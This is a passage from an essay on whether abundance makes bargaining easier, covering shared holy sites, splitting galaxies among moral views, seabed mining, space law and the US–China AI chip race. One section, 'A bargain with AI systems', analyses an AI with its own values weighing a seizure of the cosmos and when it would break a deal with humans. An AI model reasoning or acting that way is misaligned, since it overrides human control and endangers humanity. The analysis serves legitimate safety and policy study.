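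Sosis is more hopeful about settling disputes over a holy land than over a shrine within it. A shrine has clear physical boundaries, but people's idea of a holy land is usually abstract and may not match any line on a map, so believers can keep that idea intact while their government gives up some of the territory. This may be partly how Israel was able to leave Gaza.

### Recognition first, money afterwards

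Money can still matter once the insult has been addressed. In 1951 Israel was desperately short of funds, but it refused to discuss payment from West Germany for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then acknowledged the Jews' immeasurable suffering in a speech to the German parliament. Atran and Axelrod call the speech half-hearted because Adenauer claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes, but it was enough to begin reconciliation, and reparations followed.

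Interviews with Israeli and Palestinian leaders in 2007 found a similar order of priorities. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a deal without a right of return and rejected it more firmly when the interviewers added substantial American aid to it. He said an apology would be important "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost houses and land. Binyamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, said he would consider a two-state solution if Palestinians sincerely recognised a Jewish state, but he also wanted border changes to put Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

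Abundance could help a lot with the houses and the missiles. A very rich world could build the refugees new towns, rehouse the settlers and pay for much better defences, so that each side risked less by conceding. It could do little about the apology, because a government can't buy remorse and people may reject an apology that looks insincere. Recognition can also be hard for those who give it. Atran and Axelrod note that letting Muslim girls wear headscarves in French state schools would seem trivial to most Americans, but it conflicts with an ideal of civic equality that many people in France hold sacred.

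More money could also win over non-absolutists, who made up 54% of the settlers and 46% of the students. A generous offer reduced their opposition. Whether that makes a settlement more likely depends on who can block it. In a referendum, they might outvote the absolutists. But a small group of angrier absolutists could derail the deal with a few bombings, so an offer that raises average support could still make peace less likely.

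The experiments didn't test wealth that arrives whether or not anyone compromises. Absolutists would have less reason to resent such wealth, but also no new motive to share Jerusalem, because nobody would be asking them to give up the city in return.

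## Dividing the galaxies among moral views

Dividing up space should be one of the easiest cases for the abundance argument. Unlike contested sites such as Jerusalem's Temple Mount, galaxies number in the billions, and hardly anyone has strong feelings about any of them except our own. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society where most people want a future that common sense would call wonderful, while a smaller group of total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, and each group gets nearly the best future possible by its own standards.

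People with different moral views would have a lot to share. One estimate puts the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy beyond Earth that a spacefaring civilisation could eventually reach, at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives a higher limit. The expansion of space will keep us from ever affecting 95% of the galaxies we can now see, but that still leaves at least 10²¹ stars in about 20 billion galaxies, enough to give ten billion people two galaxies each.

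The split works because the majority's values are resource-satiable and the utilitarians' are linear. Suppose a single star would give the majority half of what it wants, and its satisfaction follows the earlier formula, x/(x + 1). The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so it would give the majority at least 99.999999999% of what it wants. The utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion, or 0.000000005% of what they want. If the groups had divided the galaxies equally, the utilitarians would have lost half of what they want, and the majority would have gained almost nothing from having ten billion galaxies instead of one.

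The utilitarians still need something to trade for the galaxies. If they are 1% of the population and everyone starts with an equal share, they own 1% of the Milky Way, or about a billion stars. They can offer those stars and whatever they own on Earth in return for nearly 20 billion galaxies. This offer is very small compared with what they would receive, but the majority may accept it if nobody else makes an offer.

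The majority must also not mind what the utilitarians do with their galaxies. The utilitarians might fill them with hedonium, which is matter made into computers that run the same moment of bliss over and over. Someone who thinks this is a desecration has a preference about what other people do, which owning the Milky Way doesn't satisfy.

### When both groups want every galaxy

If the majority's values are also linear, every galaxy given to one group is unavailable to the other. An equal split gives each group half of what it wants, whether there are four galaxies or 20 billion.

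A larger cosmos can even make fighting more attractive. Suppose a war would destroy two galaxies' worth of resources, the winner would take the rest, and group A has a 60% chance of winning. The table shows what A can expect, measured in galaxies if its values are linear and as a percentage of what it wants if they are satiable. In the satiable case, one galaxy gives A half of what it wants.

| Galaxies in total | Linear A, equal split | Linear A, war | Satiable A, equal split | Satiable A, war |
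|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 67% | 40% |
| 20 | 10 | 10.8 | 91% | 57% |
| 20 billion | 10 billion | 12 billion | almost 100% | 60% |

With linear values, A should share if there are fewer than 12 galaxies and fight if there are more. With satiable values, A should always share, and the case for sharing gets stronger as the cosmos gets larger.

This assumes that the damage from war stays the same as the prize grows. If war destroyed a fifth of everything, A could expect only 48% of the total from fighting, so it should share however large the prize is. A war on Earth over who will later settle space could do either fixed or proportional damage. Losing cities, or even a whole planet's industry, is a tiny loss compared with 20 billion galaxies. But if the war had a 20% chance of killing everyone, A's expected share would again fall to 48%. Linear groups that stand to gain galaxies therefore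 have good reason to fear extinction, but little reason to fear lesser damage.

### How wealth brings out linear wants

Linear values could matter even though few people today say they want galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that wealth pushes people towards wanting them, and if that is right, linear values could become common.

A woman might get logarithmic utility from comfort and also have a faint wish for monuments to her family. Suppose each pound she spends on monuments is worth as much to her as an extra pound of comfort once she already spends £1 million on it. With less than £1 million, she spends it all on comfort and may not even know that she cares about monuments. With £1 billion, she spends £1 million on comfort and the other 99.9% on monuments.

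Even a weak desire for more galaxies could make the galaxy split a bad deal for the majority. Suppose each galaxy the majority owns adds a billionth as much value as satisfying all its satiable wants. Twenty billion galaxies would then add 20 times as much value as satisfying those wants. Owning only the Milky Way would therefore give the majority about 5% of the value it could have.

Some linear wants may be ordinary. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, people in the scenario's epilogue receive claims to resources in space that they can sell, and some people who were rich before advanced AI buy other people's galaxies. Everyone else is poor by comparison but rich by 2026 standards.

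The reply's objection is that the difference is in how long people live, not how many luxuries they have. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and that energy could keep a mind running about a thousand times longer. Someone with one galaxy would therefore die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand.

Whether this would bother people depends on whether they value their trillionth year of life as much as their fortieth, which most people today have never had to think about. But far more people want to avoid death than want to own a galaxy, and if that desire doesn't fade as they live longer, the common-sense majority may already have linear values.

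Moorhouse and MacAskill also make a rough guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences by the time people bargain, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people whose preferences are roughly linear. If all the altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of the population does. Utilitarians would then have many rival bidders for distant galaxies.

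People with linear values could also come to hold a larger share of wealth without anyone changing their mind. People who care about the far future as much as the present have more reason to save. If their wealth grew by 5% a year and everyone else's by 4%, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's would grow about 14,000-fold in a thousand years. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that patient people aren't necessarily altruistic, and that this process won't matter if people make the main decisions early and can't reverse them.

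Abundance could also widen moral disagreements by letting people pursue their views much further. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to people who set out from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles. A hedonist, who values pleasure, and someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what you want can agree today that curing malaria would be good. With the technology to redesign minds, the hedonist might create beings in a bliss so uniform that they barely want anything, which the other person would consider a poor sort of life.

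Even utilitarians might split into sects, because two people who both want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. If there were a thousand sects, each convinced that only its own design was worth building, an equal division would give each a thousandth of the galaxies.

### Trades between people with different tastes

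Moorhouse and MacAskill think that moral trade could still do a lot of good. In one of their examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better as a result. Groups in space could trade in the same way if one wanted rocky planets to live on and another wanted to preserve beautiful regions. They could also trade if one was more willing to bet on a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled.

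Differing tastes can help even when both groups have linear values. Suppose there are ten nearby galaxies and ten distant ones. Group A values each nearby galaxy at 3 and each distant one at 1, and group B values them the other way round. If they split both kinds equally, each group gets a total value of 20. If A takes all the nearby galaxies and B all the distant ones, each gets 30. This 50% gain would be the same with a billion times as many galaxies of each kind, so it comes from the groups' different tastes rather than from abundance.

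In practice, though, a preference for nearby galaxies does little to help two groups agree on a division. Only a few galaxies are near us, and once one group has bought them, both may still want the remaining billions equally.

Different attitudes to time are a more promising basis for trade. Suppose a woman discounts the future by 1% a year. To her, a galaxy's worth of matter arriving in 10,000 years is worth about as much as a few grams of it today. Other large galaxies are millions of light years away, so she would happily sell her claim to all of them for something she could use now, and a patient utilitarian would happily buy it. Impatient people behave as though their values were satiable, because most of the cosmos would arrive too late to interest them. However, longer lives might make people more patient and so remove the difference that makes this trade possible.

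Two groups may also be able to use the same resources to serve both their values. If one group cares about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose such a society achieves 90% as much bliss as one designed only for bliss, and 90% as much wisdom as one designed only for wisdom. Then each group gets 90% of what it would have if it owned everything. Two groups with equal shares do better by combining their aims as long as the combination gives each more than 50%.

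Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that linear values would often combine so well, because each view's best use of resources is likely to be very specific. In their counter-example, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different deities, and nobody can worship both at once. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob could each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, even though their own views seem more alike.

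An equal split is worse for Annie and Bob if they think worshipping the wrong god is bad rather than merely worthless. Suppose each counts a galaxy of correct worship as +1 and a galaxy of false worship as −1. An equal split of 20 billion galaxies is then worth zero to both, the same as leaving space empty. If false worship counts as −2, the split is worth −10 billion to each, and the more galaxies they split equally, the worse off both are. They would do best to agree to leave the galaxies empty, if each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

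### A contract with Andromeda

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to write contracts that nobody can break, but Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) explains why contracts between galaxies might be difficult to enforce. For example, Earl, on Earth, agrees to run hedonium for Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl probably looks much the same as one running hedonium. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his own promise for two million years before he finds out.

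The proposed solution is to put a superintelligent AI on every probe that leaves the solar system. This "nightwatchman", named after the minimal state Nozick defended, would be stronger than anyone else in the colony. It would protect property, stop people from destroying the universe or causing suffering on an enormous scale, and enforce contracts when both parties asked it to. It would also prevent new probes from leaving without a copy of it on board. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves.

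The essay raises several serious objections to its own proposal. People might write bad rules and be unable to change them, and a bug in the nightwatchman could affect every colony at once. The AI would probably have to monitor every large factory and inspect what computers were doing, which some people would find intolerable even if it interfered very little. The essay says its authors would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

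The code is also harder to agree on than its length suggests. A comment on *AI 2040* points out that, according to the scenario's own plan for space, torture and slavery are hard to define and defining them may need superintelligent help. Vegans and ranchers would disagree about whether a ban on mass suffering should cover cattle. People who think that digital minds can't suffer would object to inspections of their computers. On Earth, the losing side can at least hope to move to a country with different laws, but the same nightwatchman would enforce the code in every star system.

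### Threats

Threats could undo the gains from trade. In a trade, both sides can think the world is better because they met. But suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources, he will think the world would have been better without her, whether or not he gives in. As people become richer, they can also do more of what their rivals most fear.

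Carrying out even a few threats could be disastrous on views that give bad things much more weight than good ones. If the same resources can do a hundred times more harm than good, spending 1% of all resources on harm cancels the good the other 99% could do. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who refuse to make threats may lose most of their resources to people who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats closely, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on them because knowing more about threats can make them more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill are also unsure whether groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last.

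They then ask which moral views could expect a mostly great future, meaning one that achieves most of the value possible. That depends on whether a view limits how much value there can be, how heavily it weighs bad things, and how it combines good and bad.

Suppose a moral view has a ceiling of 100, and the future contains a million units of good and a thousand of bad. If the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, the result is 999,000, so the future scores 100. If it counts good and bad separately, with a ceiling of 100 on the good and a floor of −100 on the bad, the future scores zero. With no floor, it scores −900. On this last view, once the good has reached the ceiling, additional resources can only make the future worse.

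| What the view says | Chance of a mostly great future if people carry out some threats | Chance if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, subtracts bad from good first, bad doesn't weigh much more | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling, subtracts bad from good first, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Ceiling, counts good and bad separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No ceiling, bad doesn't weigh much more | Uncertain, and unlikely unless it combines well with other views | Unlikely unless it combines well with other views |
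| No ceiling, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Unlikely unless it combines well with other views |

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this to whichever moral view is correct, but any group can use it to judge a deal by its own values. For views with a ceiling, preventing threats matters more than adding galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should try hard to prevent threats even if that requires sacrifices. They also recommend giving easily satisfied views a small share of all resources, much as others have proposed for an extremely rich Earth.

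### Values that favour growth

The galaxy split could also fail after everyone has agreed to it, if some groups expand faster than others. A standard argument is that groups with good values needn't lose such a race, because a utilitarian can copy everything a ruthless rival does to gain resources and use them differently only at the end.

But this doesn't work if the rival wants nothing except to grow. Writers on the far future call such values "locust-like". Suppose that burning up most of a galaxy would make the next wave of probes 1% faster. The locusts would do it because they have no other use for the galaxy, but the utilitarians wouldn't because they want to use it. If the utilitarians' probes travel at 80% of the speed of light, the locusts' probes would reach a galaxy ten million light years away about 124,000 years earlier, which should be plenty of time to claim and fortify it.

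If two utilitarian sects are wasting galaxies in a race that neither wants, they can both gain by agreeing to slow down. Agreements don't help much against locusts, because a locust enjoys the waste and wouldn't see a slower race as an improvement. Groups may also fall behind in a race because they refuse to lie, take time to reflect on their values, or have fragile human bodies to protect.

The most hopeful reply is that defence may be much easier than attack in space. An attacker must send everything across enormous distances, while whoever arrived first has had time to build defences from local materials. If defence does have this advantage, a group could protect its galaxy with a small fraction of its resources, and locusts would keep only what they reached first. Nobody knows whether it does, and very large structures might be easy targets.

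The size of the defender's advantage would affect how small a share anyone could safely accept. If a defender can hold off an attacker with a thousand times its resources, the people of the Milky Way are safe from an alliance of up to a thousand similar galaxies, but the split leaves 20 billion in the hands of others. Most of those are too far away to join an attack soon. Even so, a group that takes only what it needs for a good life may have too little to defend itself.

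Strong defences also have drawbacks. Forethought's nightwatchman essay points out that if nobody can conquer a neighbour, a neighbour who creates astronomical amounts of suffering can't be stopped. Strong defences don't prevent a wasteful race for unclaimed galaxies. They might not protect anyone from a neighbour who destroyed the universe, for instance by setting off, if physics allows it, a change in the vacuum of space that spread at the speed of light.

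One could instead forbid people to create beings with locust-like values, or limit how fast anyone may expand. That may be necessary if defence turns out to be weak. But someone would need enough power to enforce these rules on everybody, and might also use it against harmless groups. For example, a religion that told its followers to fill the heavens with their descendants could look much like a locust to its neighbours.

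### A bargain with AI systems

Humans might also have to share the galaxies with AI systems that have their own values. One proposal is to offer these systems most of the cosmos in return for leaving humans a limited share.

Suppose an AI with linear values has a 10% chance of seizing everything and gets nothing if it fails. It should accept any reliable offer of more than 10% of the galaxies. Humans with satiable values could offer 99%, because they would still have 200 million galaxies.

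But the AI may get stronger after the deal. Once its chance of taking the rest is above 99%, it should break the agreement and try. Humans can reduce this incentive by asking for less. If they keep only the Milky Way, the AI could gain only one more galaxy on top of almost 20 billion, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything should deter it. This is one of the better arguments that abundance helps, because if Earth were all there was, any share that humans could live on would be a large part of the total.

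The argument still holds only if the AI faces some risk or cares at least slightly about keeping its word. An AI that was certain to win and indifferent to humans would take the Milky Way too. An AI might also attack because it feared that humans would build a rival. Humans with linear values would gain very little from a deal that gave away almost everything.

*On owning galaxies* (2026) criticises people who expect to trade shares in AI companies for galaxies, because it doubts that property rights will survive superintelligence. A commenter replies that companies will probably train their AI systems to serve users and obey the law, as a good remote worker would. If that training still holds when the systems become superintelligent, governments can ask them how to preserve existing institutions, and humans wouldn't have to bargain for a share of the galaxies. The disagreement is about whether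 AI developers can control what they build, which doesn't depend on how many galaxies there are.

### Who has something to trade

All these bargains depend on who owns the galaxies at the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if only a few people have power, most moral views may have no one to represent them in the bargaining. The utilitarians in their example can trade for distant galaxies only if they already own something the majority wants.

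Giving everyone an equal claim would solve this at first, but people might then sell their claims too cheaply. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* compares tradable claims to the vouchers that ordinary Russians received for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. The reply therefore suggests forbidding people to sell their space resources, as many countries forbid them to sell their organs.

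The woman who wanted monuments shows why the ban might be sensible. She would gladly trade two galaxies for a house while she has only £50,000, and might bitterly regret it once she was rich. But the ban would also prevent the galaxy split. If the utilitarians were 1% of the population, they would get only 1% of the galaxies, while the majority held billions that it might never use. According to the reply that proposes the ban, it would block some trades that benefit both sides, but nearly everyone would probably find some use for their share.

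Another option is to hand out the resources slowly. The same reply suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light years first and leaving each shell beyond that for a later contest or civic process. According to the reply, *AI 2040* suggests something similar, with people distributing 10% of resources now, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. People could correct early mistakes in later rounds and would have time to learn what they wanted. One commenter points out that people could also clone themselves to win a larger share of the next round. The author answers that the rules could count all of a person's clones as one claimant.

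Countries may not wait for any of these plans. *How to make the future better* warns that a country with a temporary technological lead could make it permanent by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. It might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and could then outgrow its rivals without fighting them. The essay suggests delaying widespread settlement and mining in space to keep other options open.

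The United States currently has the best chance of gaining such a lead. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and how this might shape a grand bargain with China. Novelly's *Trump calls for space development on election night* (2026) reports that in November President Trump called for "a permanent presence by American citizens" in outer space. If one country ends up controlling most of space, people elsewhere will have to persuade it to share before they can trade galaxies among themselves.

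## Agreeing before the wealth arrives: the deep seabed and the AI race

Bostrom and colleagues argue that countries are easier to persuade to share the gains from advanced AI before anyone knows which country will win. Nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it, so everyone is still partly behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, choosing rules without knowing what position they will hold. Most people would prefer a certain fortune to a small chance of a colossal one, so cautious parties should want something like insurance, in which the winner gives part of the gains to everyone else.

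Homeowners likewise buy fire insurance because none of them knows whose house will burn. After a fire, the neighbours whose houses did not burn have no selfish reason to start sharing the cost.

Suppose A and B start with equal resources, have logarithmic utility and compete to control the expansion. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share of the enlarged total that each would accept instead of competing. In the last two columns, the winner takes all the growth and the loser keeps only what it started with.

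| Chance a party thinks it has of winning | Winner takes 90% of the total, any growth | Winner takes all the growth, g = 1.5 | Winner takes all the growth, g = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 47% | 2% |
| 80% | 58% | 58% | 22% |
| 95% | 81% | 64% | 68% |

A deal is possible if the two smallest acceptable shares add up to less than 100%. If both parties think their chances are even, they can agree in every column. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, their minimum shares add up to 116% in each of the first two columns but only 44% in the last. So abundance makes insurance far more attractive when the loser would otherwise be left behind, and it can allow a deal despite considerable overconfidence. But two parties that are each 95% sure of winning can't agree in any column. People with linear values don't want insurance at all, because to them an even chance of everything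 is as good as a guaranteed half.

The poor may also have less reason to insure, since they could expect to gain if AI reshuffled everyone's position at random.

### Promises from the stronger side

Insurers pay out because courts can force them to, but no court could force a country with superintelligent AI to hand over part of its gains. By that point, the country might not need anything from other countries either.

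Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Take Fearon's two states again, which both want $100 and can each spend $20 to fight for an even chance of getting it. Suppose one of them will be certain to win from next year on. It could then gain $80 by fighting, so it will insist on at least that much, leaving the other with $20 at most. Fighting today is worth $30 on average to the state that is falling behind, so it should attack now. Both would do better by splitting the money, but the rising state can't convince its rival that it will keep a promise it will soon have no reason to keep.

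Abundance can remove this motive if a war today would prevent the growth. The weaker state could then win at most the original total by fighting. After a thousandfold expansion, a thousandth of the new total is worth just as much, so the weaker state should wait even if it expects the winner to share very little. But if a war would only decide who controls the expansion, the weaker state has the same reason to attack as before.

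States can also prepare for the division without going to war. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* asks what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives, and suggests that this phase may be the most dangerous. The prospect of a settlement might even encourage the scramble, because if everyone expects the deal to respect whatever each side holds when it is signed, each side has a reason to grab as much as it can beforehand.

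One way around the commitment problem is to share benefits early. Trager (2022) considers whether rivals in a technology race could copy the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states with nuclear weapons share civilian nuclear technology and other states agree not to build bombs. The states without weapons can see whether the technology arrives and reconsider if it stops. Promises about the distant future can be less reliable. Under the same treaty, the nuclear powers undertook to negotiate towards disarmament, but more than fifty years later all five that the treaty recognises still have their weapons.

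### A common heritage, until somebody could mine it

Countries tried to agree about the deep seabed before anyone had mined it commercially. Potato-sized lumps of nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, known as polymetallic nodules, lie scattered over parts of the ocean floor. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters to be the common heritage of mankind. The declaration passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, but it didn't fix anyone's share.

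The detailed rules took another twelve years. Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created an International Seabed Authority to license miners and distribute some of the proceeds. One rule worked like having one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice. A company had to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and the Authority would choose one to keep for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.

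In April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it, while Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. President Reagan accepted much of the treaty but objected to Part XI, which he said would limit production, force companies to transfer their technology, give the United States too little say in the Authority's decisions, and let other countries impose amendments on it.

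By then it was fairly clear who would be able to mine first. American, European and Japanese companies had spent years developing equipment, and in 1980 Congress had passed a law allowing the United States to license its own miners. The insurance argument predicts this outcome, because a party that expects to win has little reason to support a scheme that takes from the winner.

In 1994 governments revised Part XI in favour of the countries with the technology. They dropped compulsory technology transfer and the production limits, ended the duty to finance the Enterprise, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. The United States signed the revision, but the Senate has never approved the treaty. Metal prices had fallen since the 1970s and commercial mining looked decades away, so governments probably thought they were giving up little. In this case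 countries found it easier to agree when they expected less wealth, the opposite of what we would expect if abundance made agreement easier.

The nodules have since become more attractive, partly because they contain metals used in batteries. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law, and one of his stated aims was to counter China's growing influence over seabed minerals. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries had explored under contracts from the Authority, applied to the United States within days.

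The US ocean agency has since certified the company's application for an exploration licence. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), this was the first such certification since Trump took office, and conservation groups sued over it in September. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision by mid-December on both the licence and a commercial mining permit. The company's shares rose 13% on the morning of the announcement.

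Other companies are following. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a second firm cleared an early regulatory step in June. By October, the areas claimed under American rules, in US waters and on the high seas, rivaled in size those the Authority had licensed, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size*.

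The Authority still has no rules for commercial mining. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) records that it had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that its council delayed the mining rules again that month. A company that has spent heavily on exploration has an obvious reason to apply instead to a government that will make a decision.

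More than 40 governments instead want a moratorium on mining until scientists understand the environmental risks, so a larger share wouldn't satisfy them. Countries also can't avoid the dispute by mining separate areas. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, points out that mining stirs up sediment that drifts across licence boundaries. He argues that duties to prevent pollution bind the United States as customary law even though it never joined the convention.

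The United States never promised to share the minerals, so it isn't breaking a promise now. The commitment problem concerns winners who make promises and later break them, but on the seabed the likely winner saw what the rules would require it to give up and stayed out. The seabed is only a modest test of the abundance argument, because the nodules were never going to make anyone a thousand times richer, and for most of the period nobody could mine them at a profit.

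### Owning the ore but not the Moon

Space law left more undecided. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to appropriate the Moon or other parts of outer space by any means, but it has no explicit rule on who owns ore once someone has mined it. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws.

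Defenders of these laws compare mining in space to fishing on the high seas, where a fisherman owns his catch even though nobody owns the sea. Critics can reply that ice, unlike fish, doesn't replenish itself, so a company that removes all the ice from a lunar crater has taken what made the crater worth having. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to settle the question by declaring the Moon's resources a common heritage, but the United States, Russia and China haven't joined it.

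More than a hundred countries have joined the Outer Space Treaty, including all the leading space powers. The comparison with the seabed suggests that anyone who wants an early agreement about AI wealth faces an awkward choice. Rules vague enough for everyone to accept leave countries to argue about the division later, when the strong know they are strong, but precise rules give the country most likely to win a reason to refuse them.

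### Visible progress, tighter controls

In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that visible AI progress would make policies that led countries to fight over resources in the South China Sea "just look absurd". AI progress is now visible, and the two largest powers have responded partly by competing harder for chips and models.

The United States and China did find some trades that benefited both in 2025. In August President Trump agreed to let the chip designer Nvidia sell the H20, a deliberately weakened AI chip, in China if it gave the US government 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it, citing security risks. In October Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to suspend some trade restrictions for a year, including new Chinese controls on rare earths and an American rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A one-year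 truce requires little trust because either side can decline to renew it.

Both governments proposed or imposed new controls in late 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that on 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

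On 19 November the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips that they couldn't import. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

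These rules look more like a scramble than the change of heart Drexler hoped for. Chips can help a country get rich, but they can also help it fight, and a government that controls them will be in a stronger position when the time comes to divide the gains. However, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, think limits on hardware exports and model access may slow the spread of dangerous capabilities but are unlikely to be comprehensive or durable.

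Drexler could fairly reply that his prediction assumed draft agreements would be ready. The controls of 2026 can't show what governments would have done if they had been. But that reply makes the prediction hard to refute, because whenever rivals keep competing, a defender can say that nobody had prepared enough.

In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for control over the speed of development, not for a way to share the proceeds, and they don't speak for any government. Governments have reached narrower agreements. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

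### Greed or fear

Governments could be competing because they want a larger share of the wealth or because they fear domination. Wanting a larger share should matter less once they see that even a small share will be enormous, but the fear may grow, since a rival will have a thousand times as much to spend on weapons.

The H20 episode is some evidence that fear matters, since a buyer who cared only about profit would presumably have welcomed the chips. But China also wants to build up its own chipmakers, and governments often cite security when they want to protect an industry. Trump's seabed order is also ambiguous, because it mentions both economic benefits and China's influence. We can't tell from either dispute how much each motive contributes, so the fact that neither has been settled doesn't refute the claim that abundance weakens greed. The disputes do count against the idea that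 governments will agree just because there is more to gain.

Several writers on the AI race treat security as the main problem. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr worries about what would happen if the United States or China thought the other was on the verge of superintelligence, and he proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before human-level AI or from the race itself.

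Drexler comes to a similar view in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on his recent essays, where he writes that radical abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". Sharing more wealth doesn't stop a country's rivals from using their resources against it. He thinks countries will also need defences that work and ways of checking that their rivals aren't about to attack.

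### How much trust defences could replace

Drexler's May 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation* includes a table of payoffs for two great powers. If both cooperate, each gets 95 points. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both seek domination, either could win. Drexler says that informed and rational states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other.

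His numbers don't quite support this. If B is certain to cooperate, A gets 95 points by cooperating and 100 by dominating. If B seeks domination, A loses everything by cooperating. Each side therefore does better by seeking domination whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke (2025) argues that a superintelligence race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too.

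Good defences would turn Drexler's table into a trust dilemma. Suppose an attempt to dominate a cooperative rival can fail, and that a failed attacker gets −100. The attempt is then worth less than the 95 points from peaceful cooperation unless its chance of success is at least 97.5%. Abundance raises this threshold. If peaceful cooperation were worth only 50 points, a 75% chance of success would be enough to justify an attack.

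Each side would still need some trust in the other. Suppose a power that fights off an attack gets zero points, and that each has an even chance of winning if both seek domination. If attacks on a cooperative rival succeed 90% of the time, A should cooperate only if it is at least 86% sure that B will. If defences reduce the success rate to 50%, A needs to be only about 34% sure. Defences can therefore replace much of this trust, which is the most persuasive part of Drexler's proposal.

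He admits in a footnote that the five-point gap between peace and victory may be too small, since it leaves out "the joys of crushing an adversary" and of recovering sacred national soil. If victory were worth 150 points, a 78% chance of success would justify an attack. Concern for rank and sacred values is a familiar problem, and here it makes war more likely.

Defences would also help with the commitment problem. If a weaker country could protect its share, it wouldn't have to rely on a stronger country's promise to share. In the 2024 essay on goal alignment, Drexler asserts that this kind of stability is possible even when resources are very unequal, but he defers the argument.

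### Building shields by the million

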